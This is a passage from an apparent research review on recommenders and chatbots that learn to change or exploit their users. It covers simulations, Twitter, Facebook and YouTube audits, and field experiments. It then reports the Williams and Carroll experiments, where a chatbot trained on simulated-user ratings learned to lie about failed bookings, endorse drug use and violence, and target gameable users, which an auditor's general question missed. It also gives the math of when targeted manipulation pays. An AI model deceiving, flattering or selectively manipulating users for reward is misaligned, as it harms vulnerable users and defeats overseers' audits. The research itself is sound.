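| Engagement (current preferences) | 5.7 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Value under initial preferences | 2.0 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Value under natural shifts | 2.0 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Sum | 9.7 | 6.3 | 12.9 | 16.1 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by driving users into one region of the circle. The content they ended up consuming had slightly negative value according to their original preferences. The short-horizon recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

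The penalty largely stopped this. The penalized systems were trained on the sum, so their higher sum is expected. It shows that the penalty can steer a recommender, but not that the sum is the right measure of a user's good. Engagement fell by 30% compared with the unpenalized long-horizon system, to below what the plain short-horizon recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

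A real platform could not observe its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the exercise with the network's estimates. A penalized recommender trained only on the learned simulator still scored 15.5 on the true users, against 3.4 for an unpenalized one. The estimates also ranked the policies correctly. However, they understated the harm from the system that most needed flagging, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender in the table. Its estimated sum was 8.9, and its true sum was 6.3.

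The random baseline also has a problem, because a random feed would sometimes show the science lover a gossip video, and in the example one video is enough to change their preferences. That change is "natural" only in the sense that optimization didn't determine its direction.

### Whose preferences should count?

Penalizing departures from a baseline assumes that someone knows which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues took up this question in their 2024 paper, using a formal model called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, consists of

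- the states S that the world can be in
- the actions A available to the system
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state
- a reward function R.

The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition rule determines the next θ as well as the next state. An action can therefore change how the person will judge later actions.

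In their main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after the first step, zero after the second and positive from the third, so its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him. The original Bob would never want to be shown conspiracy theories, even after his conversion, while the converted Bob always would, so no policy is best by both standards.

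Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what the system should maximize:

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
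| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Can still reward unwanted influence, and gives up on improving on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, with a horizon of one | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
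| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person the system could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

In the gossip example, two gossip videos are worth a total of 1.1 by the user's preferences at the time of watching, against 1.0 for science. By the user's final preferences, the gossip videos are worth 0.8 each, or 1.6 in total, so maximizing final reward creates an even stronger incentive to change the user. A system trained this way would do so even with a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge a reply after it has affected them.

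Maximizing initial reward doesn't fully solve the problem, even though gossip is worth only 0.6 under the initial preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, maximizing initial reward means keeping him one, and pulling him back if he loses interest. It can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximized initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there.

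ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the paper's own proposal. A policy qualifies only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as having no system. From the qualifying policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. This allows influence that every version would welcome, such as good tutoring. But in Bob's case, the ordinary Bob rejects any conspiracy theory, so the system does nothing. The constrained version of real-time reward also permits only inaction in most of the paper's examples.

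Carroll and colleagues doubt that a better formula could escape the dilemma, because the same mathematics can describe good and bad influence. Suppose that Bob hates piano practice at first and comes to love it. The numbers could be identical to those in the conspiracy theory example, but many people would call this system a good teacher. The cases differ in whether the change was legitimate, which the rewards do not capture. The toy examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

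### The modellers assume how users change

The main objection to all these simulations is that their designers built in the effect they are supposed to reveal. Krueger and colleagues say that users of their simulated news site change by construction. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that makes users polarize. Carroll and colleagues chose their 2022 set-up so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and they say that not every real setting will have that property. If real people's tastes barely respond to recommendations, or respond in ways a recommender cannot use to increase its reward, the incentive disappears.

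Simulation results can depend heavily on how users are assumed to behave. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who notice what a platform is doing and adjust their clicking. Under one clicking rule, a user's opinion settles between its starting point and the position the platform promotes. Under another, the opinion returns to its starting point, but the user leaves the platform. A third rule keeps the opinion's drift below a limit the user has set. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) says that simulation studies of recommenders vary so much in approach, and report so little about their methods, that their results are hard to interpret, generalize or replicate.

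Researchers have defended their simulations in several ways. Krueger and colleagues compare training methods within the same environment, so their claim is that selection increases a shift, whatever its normal size. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they wanted to know whether an algorithm would exploit the potential for polarization if it existed, and they took the mechanism from studies of real users. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) defends this use of simulation more generally, because realistic users are very hard to model but artificial ones can be used to test how a recommender behaves in extreme cases.

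These replies are valid but limited. The simulations show that ordinary learning algorithms, without being programmed to look for a way to change users, find one and exploit it. They cannot show how large the effect would be on a real platform.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues answered the objection most directly, by learning the dynamics from data. They still had to assume the choice model, but earlier work had assumed everything about how users change. Their preference estimates also stayed fairly accurate when they deliberately gave the network a somewhat wrong choice model. However, they tested all this on simulated users and say they cannot guarantee that it would work with real ones. The objection applies less to the 2024 paper, because it assumes full knowledge of how people change and finds that this still doesn't settle whose preferences count.

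Treating users' preferences as fixed is a risky modeling assumption. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) finds that a penalty for harmful content may have no effect on the best policy if designers ignore how recommendations alter interests.

Psychology offers some guidance on which models of preference change are plausible. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) builds on effects such as mere exposure, the well-established tendency to like things more after encountering them more often. But many experiments on these effects used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who could not read them, and provide little evidence about how a year of watching videos changes someone's preferences.

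### Fitting the models to real users

Work from 2025 and 2026 has brought models of users closer to real data, but a gap remains. *SimUSER* (2025) replaces hand-written simulated users with language models. When its recommender showed 50 of these agents only action and horror films, they began to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The paper calls for further validation, which is needed because a language model trained on text about the exposure effect might reproduce it whether or not real film viewers show it.

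*A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) uses real film data to fit a model of how past choices relate to present preferences, but leaves preferences that change over time to future work. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) checks a model of viewers' choices at Netflix with a five-week experiment. Each of its eight groups had about a million users and saw more titles from one category, such as films, and fewer from the rest. An experiment like this can show how exposure affects what people choose, but a viewer may watch more films because the app displays more of them, without liking films any better.

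Even a lasting change in users' behaviour may not mean that their tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform temporarily boosted one category of content, and engagement stayed different after the boost ended. According to the paper, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked the category and so had rarely shown it to them, which gave them few chances to correct the mistake by clicking. The boost produced the missing clicks, and the recommender updated the feed.

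In a platform's logs, this would look much like a preference shift, because in both cases the user sees more of something and then keeps clicking on more of it. A platform using a model like the one from 2022 could mistake one for the other. To tell them apart, it could show boosted and unboosted users the same fixed feed after the boost ends. If the boosted users still click more on the boosted category, the difference comes from a change in the users, not from the feed.

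## What deployed social media and video feeds show

Critics of social media often conflate three claims about feeds. The first is that ranking posts by engagement selects material that users don't endorse on reflection. The second is that publishers adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. The third is that the algorithm learns to change what users want, because changed users give it a higher score. Recommenders have learned to do this in simulations. On real platforms, there is good evidence for the first claim (at least for political posts), fairly good evidence for the second, and very little for the third.

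### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's feed in February 2023. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the top ten tweets from each person's personalised feed, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two feeds helps separate the algorithm's effect on how many angry tweets people see from the effect of following angry accounts.

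The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations of the chronological tweets' ratings. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. On this measure, the algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed across all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but worse for political tweets, by 0.18. The audit therefore supports the claim that the algorithm selects tweets people don't want only for political tweets, not for the feed as a whole. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed, so a company choosing between the feeds by time spent would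 have launched the algorithm even though it did worse on political tweets.

Readers reported more happiness from the tweets the algorithm chose, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected readers to be happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for retention and unhappy users presumably leave, but that testing evidently hadn't removed the material that upset people.

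To test ranking by stated preference, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might get a different result, because the pool in this study was small and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it.

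The algorithm could produce these results without changing anyone. If a user already tends to reply to infuriating tweets, a system that predicts replies will show that user such tweets. But the audit captured a single moment, and it may understate the algorithm's influence, because the ranking may already have influenced which accounts people follow and what those accounts tweet.

### Facebook's 2018 change and how publishers responded

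In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of helping people find relevant content (Fortune, 2018). He presented the change as good for users' well-being. Internal documents seen by Rachel Metz of CNN Business show another reason for it, a decline in users' comments, likes and reshares.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the new metric from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Before multipliers, a post with 1,000 likes and no other response would earn 1,000 points, while a post with 50 significant comments would earn 1,500. The reported point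 values did not depend on whether the comments were kind.

Publishers and political parties noticed the effects of Facebook's algorithm change. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

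These are first-hand accounts of the mechanism from people who adapted their posts, but those people had a grievance. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that has become nastier may want to blame an algorithm. There was no comparison group of parties still posting under the old ranking. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of it. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is a fair reply to the charge that Facebook caused the divisions, but it doesn't address whether publishers changed their posts.

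Here people learned which posts the ranking formula promoted. A social media team can try different posts, see which ones spread, and make more of those without any change to the formula Facebook's staff wrote. YouTube creators had done the same earlier. According to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), they used exaggerated titles and salacious thumbnails when YouTube ranked videos by views, until it gave more weight to watch time in 2012. That change favoured creators who already made long videos, including many far-right commentators.

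Facebook's managers also used engagement metrics to decide which feed changes to keep. In the summer of 2018, the company's surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse, but tests that August showed that the ranking change had mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Data scientists later proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests on civic and health topics reduced false content, and Facebook removed the boost for those topics in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing the removal more widely, but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions metric.

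### Recommenders trained on what users do later

An algorithm has the most direct incentive to change its users when its reward includes their later behavior. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live YouTube test of one such system, which maximized total engagement over a set number of days. The test compared it with the production model, which had the same inputs and network structure but optimized only the immediate reward.

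The New York Times reported on another YouTube system, called Reinforce. In a 2019 talk, the Google Brain researcher Minmin Chen said it had raised views across the site by nearly 1% and was YouTube's most successful launch in two years. Chen added, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but disputed the ranking of the launch, and said the aim was to correct a bias towards popular videos. "State" is a technical term, so Chen's remark is not necessarily an admission of changing people. In the other YouTube test, a user's state consisted of features such as viewing history and past responses, so watching one unfamiliar video changes it.

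The fullest description of a deployed system comes from Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*. Google launched this system on the page where people watch YouTube videos, and then on the home page and Shorts. In its simplest form, it orders videos by

score = p_click ÷ (p_click + p_leave) × lift

where p_click is the chance that a viewer who looks at the video clicks on it, and p_leave is the chance that the viewer abandons the list at that point. Lift is the reward the system expects from now on if the viewer clicks, minus what it expects if the viewer abandons the list.

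Suppose two videos both have a 30% chance of a click and a 10% chance of abandonment, which makes the first factor 0.75. If one has a lift of 4 and the other a lift of 5, they score 3.0 and 3.75, so the second ranks higher. Its higher lift might come from introducing viewers to a series they would always have enjoyed, or from giving them a taste they didn't have before. The network that predicts lift learns from the total reward that followed past clicks, which doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

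The main reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watch, which is better than raw watch time. There is still an incentive to change users' tastes, because people whose tastes have changed may be sincerely satisfied. In A/B tests, the first version beat the old system by 0.21% on long-term satisfaction, and a better model of how viewers abandon lists added 0.66%. These results don't show whether anyone's tastes changed.

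Other companies have disclosed related methods. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video platform whose reward for each recommendation combines play time, likes, shares and comments. Engineers set the weights by studying how each signal related to users' future time in the app, so even the immediate reward reflects later use. Spotify's podcast recommendations, described in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), are another example. Such systems may still be exceptions to the industry's usual short-term training.

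### The nearest thing to a direct test

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse*, Rystrøm (2023) tried to use public Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test whether a commercial recommender had made its users' preferences harder to change. For each user and category, such as thrillers, Rystrøm computed a preference score by adding up the user's ratings, weighted by how well each book fitted the category. A user counted as having changed preference when this score went from more than two standard deviations above its recent average to more than two below. The "Barrier-to-Exit" is the sum of the scores in between, a proxy for the effort of showing the system that one's taste has changed.

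Among 50,626 users whose preferences had changed, the barrier rose significantly over the two decades, after adjusting for how many books they rated. This is weak evidence for the theory that companies profit from making people predictable. Ratings are only a small part of what Amazon's recommender used. The measure also leaves out people whose preferences never changed, including anyone the system had locked in completely. The barrier could also have risen because the selection of books changed, or the kind of people who rate them. Even if the recommender did cause the increase, that wouldn't show that the algorithm had learned to produce it.

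### Field experiments on YouTube and X

Experiments with random assignment can at least show whether feeds change people's attitudes. Three recent ones seem to disagree.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. Some participants got two from each side of the issue, and others got three that matched the video they had just watched and one that opposed it.

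Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed users' feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025). Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then either moved them down the feed or added more of them. The detailed results are in their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

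In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Nature, 2026).

| Study | Participants | Exposure | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883, in four experiments | One session, 23 minutes on average | Slanted recommendations mostly had none; two groups became more conservative, by 0.03 and 0.05 on a 0–1 policy scale |
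| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days, after 3 days of baseline | Warmth towards the other party rose 2.1 degrees out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and fell 2.5 with more |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Switching the algorithm on made policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; switching it off had no effect |

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. A change of 2.1 degrees out of 100 is 0.021 of the scale, and the smallest shifts in policy views that Liu and colleagues could reliably detect were 0.02 to 0.04. Feelings about a party and views on a policy are different outcomes, but an effect as small as the one on X could easily have gone undetected in the YouTube experiments. Those experiments could detect larger effects, since the choice of the first video moved moderates by two or three times the smallest detectable amount. The effects on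 X sound larger when Piccardi and colleagues equate them to about three years of the recent growth in partisan hostility in America.

The two X experiments also had different results on hostility between parties, where Gauthier and colleagues found no effect. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts and reduced exposure to them by 91% in the group shown fewer. Gauthier and colleagues studied switching between X's own feeds, which changes many things at once but changes the political mix only modestly. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one.

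Switching the algorithm on changes people's views, but switching it off does not change them back. One reason may be that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that people newly exposed to it began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off leaves those accounts in place, so part of the lasting effect is a change in the feed, as in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. This may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from switching to a chronological feed.

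Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed react differently to what they see. Only 24% of participants had been using it beforehand. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

### Why a change in attitudes does not show that the algorithm learned to cause it

To show that an algorithm has learned to change users' preferences, an experiment would have to establish that the change raises the algorithm's score, and that the algorithm makes its recommendations because of that gain. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment can't show that the gain drives the recommendations, because the researchers decided which posts to move. It also didn't settle whether the change raises the score. They found no significant effect on visits, reshares, likes or time spent, but a study of 1,256 people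 could easily miss a gain of 1%. By Chen's account, a gain of that size was enough to make a launch YouTube's best in two years.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual algorithm and found that engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched it on. But an algorithm optimized only for the next click could have produced everything they observed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological feed. If activists' posts attract immediate engagement, a short-horizon algorithm will show them, and some users will follow the activists. Those users' views may then shift, even if the shift adds nothing to the algorithm's score. Gauthier and colleagues also say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, which would be a human cause.

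Kasirzadeh and Evans switched off the effect of recommendations on users in a simulation. That is impossible with real people, but a platform could come close. It could randomly assign each user to a long-horizon or a short-horizon recommender that are otherwise alike, as in the 2019 YouTube test, and keep them on it for several months. It could then show everyone the same feed and measure what they choose. If the long-horizon group's tastes had shifted more, and towards whatever earned the recommender more reward, learned preference change would be the likely explanation. No platform appears to have published such a test.

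### Why a null result over days does not exclude slow change

The New York Times article follows a man in West Virginia who went from liberal to far-right views over several years of watching YouTube. He later moved away from those views, partly through left-wing videos that also appeared in his recommendations. He watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016. One man's history isn't enough to separate the algorithm's influence from that of the creators or his own searches, but a change like his would be hard to reproduce in a 23-minute session.

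If each session moved a viewer's attitude by 0.001 on Liu and colleagues' scale, detecting the shift would take about a million people, compared with 2,500 for a shift of 0.02. If the shifts added up, 100 sessions would move the viewer by 0.1, twice the largest effect of slanted recommendations in the table. But if half of the accumulated shift faded before each new session, the total would never exceed 0.002. A single-session experiment can't show whether the shifts add up or fade. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure, or effects on small, vulnerable groups, which an average can hide.

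There is evidence against the popular claim that YouTube steers viewers toward increasingly extreme videos. YouTube officials told The New York Times that people who watch an extreme video are, on average, recommended more moderate ones, but declined to share the data. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in real recommendations. However, they collected these after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so earlier versions may have behaved differently.

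YouTube's recommendation system probably couldn't learn to exploit changes in users that are too slow for researchers to detect. YouTube has enough viewers to measure tiny effects, but Wu and colleagues train their system on what users did over the past few days, so a taste that takes months to form and produce any benefit would barely affect its rewards. Their A/B tests ran for about a week, which is also too short to favour a version of the system because of changes that take months.

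## Chatbots trained on simulated users: the 2024 Williams and Carroll experiments

A recommender may need months to benefit from changing someone's taste, but a chatbot can get a better rating by misleading a user within a single conversation. Researchers can therefore run the whole process in a laboratory if they use simulated users instead of people. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from language models acting as users, and compared its behaviour before and after. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, invent restaurant bookings and praise political violence, because the simulated users rated such replies highly. When only 2% of the simulated users rated these replies highly, the chatbot learned to tell those users apart from the rest.

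### The training loop

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. The researchers repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 128,000 opening situations, enough that the chatbot never met the same one twice. It gives one or two replies per conversation.
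2. A second model reads the conversation and rates each reply from 1 to 10, as the user would. In most settings this was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings become positive examples, and the sixteenth with the lowest become negative examples. The rest go unused.
4. An algorithm called KTO updates the chatbot's policy, and the updated chatbot talks to new users.

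The rating in step 2 is an average of whole-number ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model gives each one. If the model puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the rating is 7.4. The researchers would have preferred to ask for a thumbs up or down directly, but the models were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as real users do. The top and bottom sixteenths stand in for the conversations that a user would have given a thumbs up or down. With the usual 160 conversations per environment, that makes ten positive and ten negative examples.

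KTO is short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Many methods for training on human preferences need pairs, meaning two replies to the same message and a note of which is better. Thumbs don't come in pairs, since each user rates one reply to their own message. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. It measures how much more likely the reply has become than it was under a reference copy of the model:

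r = log(new probability ÷ reference probability)

For a positive example, training increases σ(β(r − z)), and for a negative example it increases σ(β(z − r)). Here z estimates how far the model has moved from the reference overall, β is a setting (0.1 in these experiments), and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A positive reply with r equal to z scores 0.5. If r is 10 above z, the score is 0.73, and at 50 above it is 0.99. Further increases in r barely raise the score, so training doesn't keep making the same reply more likely.

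The choice of algorithm probably matters little. In early runs, Williams and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the best conversations, much as in the worked example of the false flight confirmations. The results were similar, though training was slower and less reliable. They argue that imperfect feedback causes the manipulation, and that a better algorithm would only make the manipulation more effective.

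Training can only reinforce what a model already produces, and a safety-trained model almost never tells someone to take heroin. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that KTO is good at picking up small changes in harmless replies that raise the rating. The ranking in step 3 probably helps, because even if all 160 replies discourage a user from gambling, some do so less firmly than others, and these become the positive examples for users who want approval. Replies in the next batch discourage gambling a little less firmly on average, and the mildest of them are milder than the mildest in the previous batch.

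### What the chatbots learned

In the main runs every simulated user was gameable. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 10.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | Before | After | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Approval of a harmful wish | 4.30 | 8.61 | Encouraging the wish |
| Booking | Not hearing about errors | 2.91 | 8.28 | Hiding a failed booking |
| Advice on risky acts | Feeling good | 8.35 | 9.50 | Leaving out the dangers |
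| Politics | Agreement with their ideology | 6.76 | 9.62 | Endorsing extreme views |

In the therapy-talk experiment, each simulated user described one of twelve problems, from overspending to violence, and wanted permission to give in to it. One was a chef who used to cook while on heroin and had a food critic coming that night. The trained chatbot called a small dose "a great idea". Another was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who was thinking of selling medicine from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The chatbot praised the plan and gave advice on not getting caught.

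The booking setting extends the failed flight booking described at the start to hotels, restaurants and events. The trained chatbot most often lied, as when it told a couple celebrating their anniversary that it had reserved a table at a rooftop restaurant, although the reservation system was down. At other times it acted as if nothing had gone wrong and asked for more details, or tried to talk the user out of the booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

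The chatbot was instructed to give ticket details only after a successful call, so the lies broke its own rules. But it was also told that users cannot see error messages and will not know about an error unless it mentions one. It therefore only had to learn that hiding an error was rewarded, because its instructions had already made clear that it could hide one.

The simulated users ask for advice on risky acts they are unsure about, such as a transplant patient who wonders about skipping a dose of the drug that stops the body from rejecting the organ. After the chatbot replies, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation picks the user's decision at random with that probability. Users who go ahead enjoy the experience and rate the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to play down the danger, and told the patient that one missed dose wouldn't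 make much difference. In this setting, it gets higher ratings by changing what users do, not only what they believe. The share of users who went ahead rose greatly, but the average rating was already high and rose by just 1.15 points, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have seen a modest improvement.

In the political conversations, the user's wording hints at a liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right outlook. The model was already fairly sycophantic before training, and afterwards it agreed with almost anything. When a user said they suspected that change sometimes requires violence, the model responded by praising Stalin.

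Some of these habits carried over to settings the chatbots hadn't been trained in. The chatbot trained on risky advice also lied about bookings, where its average rating was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model. The therapy chatbot scored 9.56 in politics, almost as high as the one trained on politics. But the booking chatbot did no better than the original with therapy users, so learning to lie about errors doesn't seem to make a model flatter people in general.

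Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. Harmful behaviour rose in these models too, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings less, so the result isn't specific to one small model. However, the Gemma runs used the same kind of simulated users, so they don't address how realistic those users are.

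### Harming 2% of users

Many therapy users would rate a chatbot higher for telling them a hard truth than for encouraging them to relapse, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with a mixed population. The gameable users gave higher ratings when the chatbot approved of what they wanted to do, and the others gave higher ratings when it advised them against it.

Each conversation began with notes that the chatbot had supposedly made about the user in earlier sessions. The notes described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced, and other users as independent. As Williams and colleagues point out, "gullible" is only a label for the gameable users. They consistently reward only approval of what they already want, and they are not easily fooled when they give ratings.

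Even when gameable users made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. The researchers illustrated this with two nearly identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. When the profile described him as independent, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the chatbot told him to yell more often and said that his wife should be more submissive.

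The ratings show how well this worked:

| Chatbot | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with all users gameable | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The chatbot trained only on gameable users did very poorly with everyone else. The one trained on the mixed population improved with both groups. With gameable users it got about half the available gain, which suggests it didn't encourage them every time or as strongly.

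As in the earlier A/B test example, the harm is not visible in the average. In a population where 2% of users are gameable, the average rises from 6.74 to 7.13. About nine tenths of that rise comes from the other 98%, who seem to be getting slightly better service.

Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a certain cue is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here ordinary training produced one. In a related model, trained with 10% gameable users, two lines in a user's notes about dependence on the therapist were enough to trigger it. The chatbot strongly advised against trying methamphetamine when the notes lacked those lines, but recommended the drug when they were included. When asked in general whether recommending drug use is ever excusable, it answered that it never is, so an auditor who asked only that question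 would have found nothing wrong.

The way the researchers selected examples may partly explain how so few users had so much influence on training. The paper's pseudocode ranks all the conversations in one list and doesn't mention separate lists for the two groups. Out of 1,000 conversations, 20 would come from gameable users, and the lowest-rated sixteenth, about 62, would become negative examples. Before training, gameable users give much lower ratings than the rest, so many of their conversations should land at the bottom. If all 20 did, these users would supply nearly a third of the negative examples, about 16 times their share of the population. Each of those examples would train the chatbot not to discourage people with such notes.

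If the code instead ranked each group separately, gameable users would supply only 2% of the examples, and the result would be more striking. A single list is arguably closer to real life, since people with strong reactions are probably more likely to press a feedback button. But with a single list, the 2% of users who are gameable may supply more than 2% of the training signal.

### Why targeting pays

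Micah Carroll explains in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* that optimizing for feedback rewards tricking users wherever the trick works. In a mixed population of users, the same reply will annoy most people, which lowers the reward. Whether the trick raises the reward overall depends on how accurately the model can identify the kind of user it is talking to.

Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model can see. Compared with an honest reply, a manipulative one gains G rating points if the user is gameable and loses L points if not. The expected change in the rating is

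qG − (1 − q)L

which is positive when q is greater than L ÷ (G + L). If G is 4 and L is 6, the threshold is 0.6. A model that maximizes its average rating should manipulate users who are more than 60% likely to be gameable and be honest with everyone else.

With a base rate of 2%, a model that knows nothing about the user has q = 0.02 and should never manipulate. A cue can change that. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a user is gameable are

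odds after the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the cue is among gameable users than among others. The odds before are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A cue that is 100 times likelier among gameable users raises the odds to 100 to 49, which makes q about 0.67, and manipulation pays. A cue that is 50 times likelier gives q of about 0.51, and it doesn't. The break-even point is a ratio of 73.5.

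The experiment's ratings give similar values. The chatbot trained only on gameable users scores 4.31 points higher than the original with gameable users and 5.37 points lower with the others. The threshold is then about 0.55, and at a base rate of 2%, a cue must be about 61 times more common among gameable users than among the others to reach it.

The notes in the main experiment easily met this requirement. Claude wrote signs of dependence into the gameable users' notes and signs of independence into the others', so the likelihood ratio was very large. This explains why Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect faded as gameable users became rarer. If one user in a thousand were gameable, the required ratio would be about 1,250, which a near-perfect label would still exceed. Exploiting gameable users would then still raise the expected reward, and the limit would be how many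 of them the chatbot encountered in training.

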